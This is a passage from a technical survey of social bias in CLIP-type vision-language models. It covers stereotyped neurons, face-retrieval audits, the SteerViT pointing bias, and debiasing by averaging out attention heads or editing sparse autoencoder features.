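Neurons for group traits also appear in the short sums of neurons that match emotion words. The sum for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, the sum for "confident" includes one for overweight people, and the sum for "accepted" includes one for LGBT symbols. CLIP may therefore match a picture to "I feel pressured" partly because the picture shows something related to Asian culture. The team's blank-image test doesn't measure how large this effect is in real photographs.

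When the East Africa neuron activates at medium strength, it is mostly responding to ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that a person's appearance gives weak evidence of a region in every picture of people, whereas flags give strong evidence but are rare. A search for pictures of East Africa could therefore favour photographs of Black people taken elsewhere. Pictures of people of African descent were even among those that most strongly activated a related neuron, which responds most to the word "Ghana".

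### From a neuron to an output

OpenAI expects such associations to persist whether developers use CLIP as it is or train it further, with effects that may be hard to see. Goh and colleagues say that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a network prejudiced. For example, CLIP's "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, might help it match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. The team treats sensitive neurons as warning signs that can direct auditors to biases they might otherwise miss, such as treating parents differently when a child's drawing is in the background.

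A neuron's associations can't settle the question because the output depends on every neuron and on the caption. In the bilinear approximation for CLIP's ResNets, and ignoring the scaling of embeddings to length one, the average difference in how well caption t matches pictures of groups A and B is:

$$\Delta_t=\sum_n\big(\bar a_n^{A}-\bar a_n^{B}\big)\,w_n(t)$$

Here $\bar a_n^{A}$ is the mean activation of neuron n on pictures of group A, and $w_n(t)$ is its weight for caption t. Neuron 1895 widens the gap for "a photo of a terrorist" only if it fires more for one group and has a positive weight for that caption. Other neurons may cancel its effect. The gap can also be large when no single neuron looks stereotyped, if many neurons each add a little to it.

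Later studies offer some support for OpenAI's prediction. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that associations in the embeddings of CLIP and a similar model carry over into image search results, though it does not fully establish that they cause the skew. The evidence is more mixed for models that developers train further. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes earlier work in which the original bias had no effect after this training, and other work in which it mattered only when the new data were scarce or biased.

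### Audits of what CLIP does with faces

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, tested four CLIP-type models with 374 words, including "terrorist" and "homemaker". They put each word in a caption and retrieved the closest matches from FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs balanced by race and gender. A face gives no evidence that someone is a terrorist, so any skew in the results comes from the model. For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly Middle Eastern men, the same association OpenAI found in neuron 1895. For "homemaker", OpenCLIP favoured women, especially Indian women.

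CLIP also makes the error we would expect from neuron 1257. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 audit by Agarwal and colleagues in which CLIP assigned Black faces to non-human classes. To show that the neuron contributes to this error, someone would have to switch it off and repeat the audit on the same model.

More training data can make the results worse. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared two ViT-L/14 models, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on the larger LAION-2B. Both models matched portraits to a list of labels that included "human being", "criminal" and dehumanising terms. The average probability of "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women. With CLIP's usual logit scale of 100, a relative shift in similarity of about 0.02 can raise a single image's probability from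 0.22 to 0.65. The internal change may therefore be small, but a system that acts on the top label would still treat people very differently.

Fewer audits cover religion and nationality. *MultiModal Bias* (2023) found that CLIP's image embeddings form clear clusters for most religions, but that the embeddings of pictures related to Islam and to Arab nationality overlap. The paper attributes the overlap to shared features in the pictures. An association with one group could therefore easily affect the other, though the overlap alone isn't evidence of prejudice.

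Captions are a likely source of these associations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often captions containing a given word accompany pictures of women or men. These frequencies explained 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's gender associations. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the tested words with people who were not white.

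Some audit results are less reliable. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, conclude that multilingual versions of CLIP have a stronger gender bias than English ones. They write that one of these models, NLLB-CLIP, has a gender skew of 2.58 on crime prompts, but their table of results by language lists 2.58 as its race skew and 0.07 as its gender skew. The two English models with vision encoders of the same size have gender skews of 1.19 and 0.45, so on this measure the table contradicts the conclusion.

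### Bias that appears when language is added

Azizi and colleagues studied a case where the vision encoder represents race and gender, but the biased output depends on layers added to it. SteerViT takes a frozen encoder, usually DINOv2, and adds six layers that let a typed phrase control which part of an image the system highlights. The team arranged four faces in a grid and used phrases that gave no visual reason to prefer any of them. They rotated the faces through all four positions to cancel out any preference for position.

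| Phrase and faces | What SteerViT chose | Without bias |
|---|---|---|
| "The person", two men and two women | A man, 84.6% of the time | 50% |
| "The man", four women of different races | The Black woman, 75.6% of the time | 25% |
| Crime words compared with occupations, four races | The Black person, 9.2 percentage points more often | 0 |
| "The monkey" compared with "the dog", four races | The Black person, 12.8 points more often | 0 |

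With the language layers switched off, the system highlighted a woman about 55% of the time in mixed groups and the Black woman 21.6% of the time among four women. DINOv2's features still encode perceived race and gender, so representing a group is not enough to produce these preferences. However, the phrase can't affect the highlighting when the language layers are off, so this control can't show whether DINOv2 itself links Black faces to crime.

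Versions of SteerViT built on MAE and SigLIP showed weaker forms of the same two main racial biases. Four other systems that find objects from typed phrases showed no crime effect on the same images. The crime effect was also smaller in real photographs, where crime words selected a Black person 2.6 points more often than occupations did.

The racial bias enters mainly through the last two language layers. Switching off one of them reduced the crime gap from 9.2 points to 0.5 and the Black woman's share for "the man" from 75.6% to 39.5%. The system could still tell men from women at least 96% of the time. Azizi and colleagues also retrained the language layers to treat matched faces alike and gave the system a way to decline a request. These changes reduced the crime gap to 1.4 points and changed accuracy on ordinary pointing and retrieval by less than one point. The retrained system declined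 99.8% of the sensitive words it had trained on, but only 62% of new ones.

### Switching off attention heads

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for gender bias in the heads of a ViT-L/14. They used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. For each occupation, they measured how strongly the model's answers depended on the person's gender with Cramér's V:

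$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

N is the number of photographs, G is the number of groups and K is the number of possible answers. χ² measures how far the answers depart from what we would expect if gender made no difference. V is 0 when men and women receive the same mix of answers and 1 when the association between gender and answer is as strong as possible.

The team selected heads whose output resembled words for a gender, then replaced each head's output with its average. Doing this to four late heads lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised overall accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Removing random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381.

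The change was much larger for doctors:

| Heads | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Four averaged out | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

One head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement. However, accuracy for nurses dropped by 5.4 points, so Yasser and colleagues present the method as a way to locate bias, not to remove it. They also chose their selection thresholds using the same bias score they report, although the random heads provide some protection against a chance result. The method did not work for age. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and averaging out the three heads selected for age did not help the older group.

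In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that carry a stereotype by comparing the model's mistakes with its correct answers on images that go against the stereotype. A head that pushes towards the wrong answer mainly in the mistakes probably carries the stereotype. They replaced the output of these heads with its average and strengthened occupation features in other heads. In a ViT-B/16, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 74.0 to 10.0 points for the ten most biased occupations, and from 16.3 to 9.4 points across all occupations tested. The images were computer-generated, and a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the answers became more accurate.

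The team then tested searches of real faces for words such as "evil" and "criminal", using the following measure:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_g\,\log\frac{r_{g,k}}{1/|G|}$$

Here $r_{g,k}$ is group g's share of the first k results, and |G| is the number of groups. Averaging out the heads reduced the skew from 0.313 to 0.168 in the ViT-B/16, which corresponds to the more common gender filling about 59% of the first 1,000 results instead of 68%. The skew fell much less in the two larger encoders.

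### Editing sparse features

Sparse features allow more precise edits than whole heads, but removing them can damage other information. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, removed gender features from a ViT-B/16 and tested it on celebrity portraits. They measured bias as the difference between the gender mix of search results and that of the whole collection. They measured damage by how well hair colour could still be identified from the embeddings in the group with the worst result, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

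| Method | Gender bias in search | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Set gender features to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove one combined gender direction | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Remove an adjusted gender direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting the features to zero roughly halved the bias but reduced hair-colour recognition almost to guessing. The other two methods use the autoencoder only to find a direction v for gender, then subtract that direction from the original embedding x:

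$$x'=x-\frac{v^{\top}x}{v^{\top}v}\,v$$

This avoids replacing the embedding with an imperfect reconstruction. The adjusted version preserves hair colour almost completely but leaves more of the bias. It works only for attributes with two values, so it can't yet handle race or religion.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026) report less damage in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. They looked for features that fire for at least 90% of the faces in one group but not in the others, and switched off the strongest one for each group. They then blended the edited embedding with the original, which probably helps preserve other information. They edited the image encoder, the text encoder or both. The table shows the gender skew in image searches for occupations, multiplied by 100.

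| Model | Unedited | Image encoder edited | Text encoder edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 33.5 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 25.1 |

Editing the text encoder worked better than editing the image encoder in the smaller model, but worse in the larger one. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) concludes that CLIP's vision encoder is more biased than its text encoder, because retraining the vision encoder alone reduced a gender gap from 0.30 to 0.08, almost as much as retraining both. But a second retraining method reduced the gap only to 0.27.

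Such experiments show where developers can reduce a bias, but the bias may have begun elsewhere. CLIP's score multiplies the gender component of the image by that of the caption, so removing either one removes their product from the score. A vision encoder that merely represents gender will therefore appear to be the source of the bias even if the stereotype is entirely in the caption's embedding.

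Hamidieh and colleagues found that correcting a CLIP model for gender bias can significantly increase its racial bias, so developers who edit units for one group need to repeat the audit for the others.
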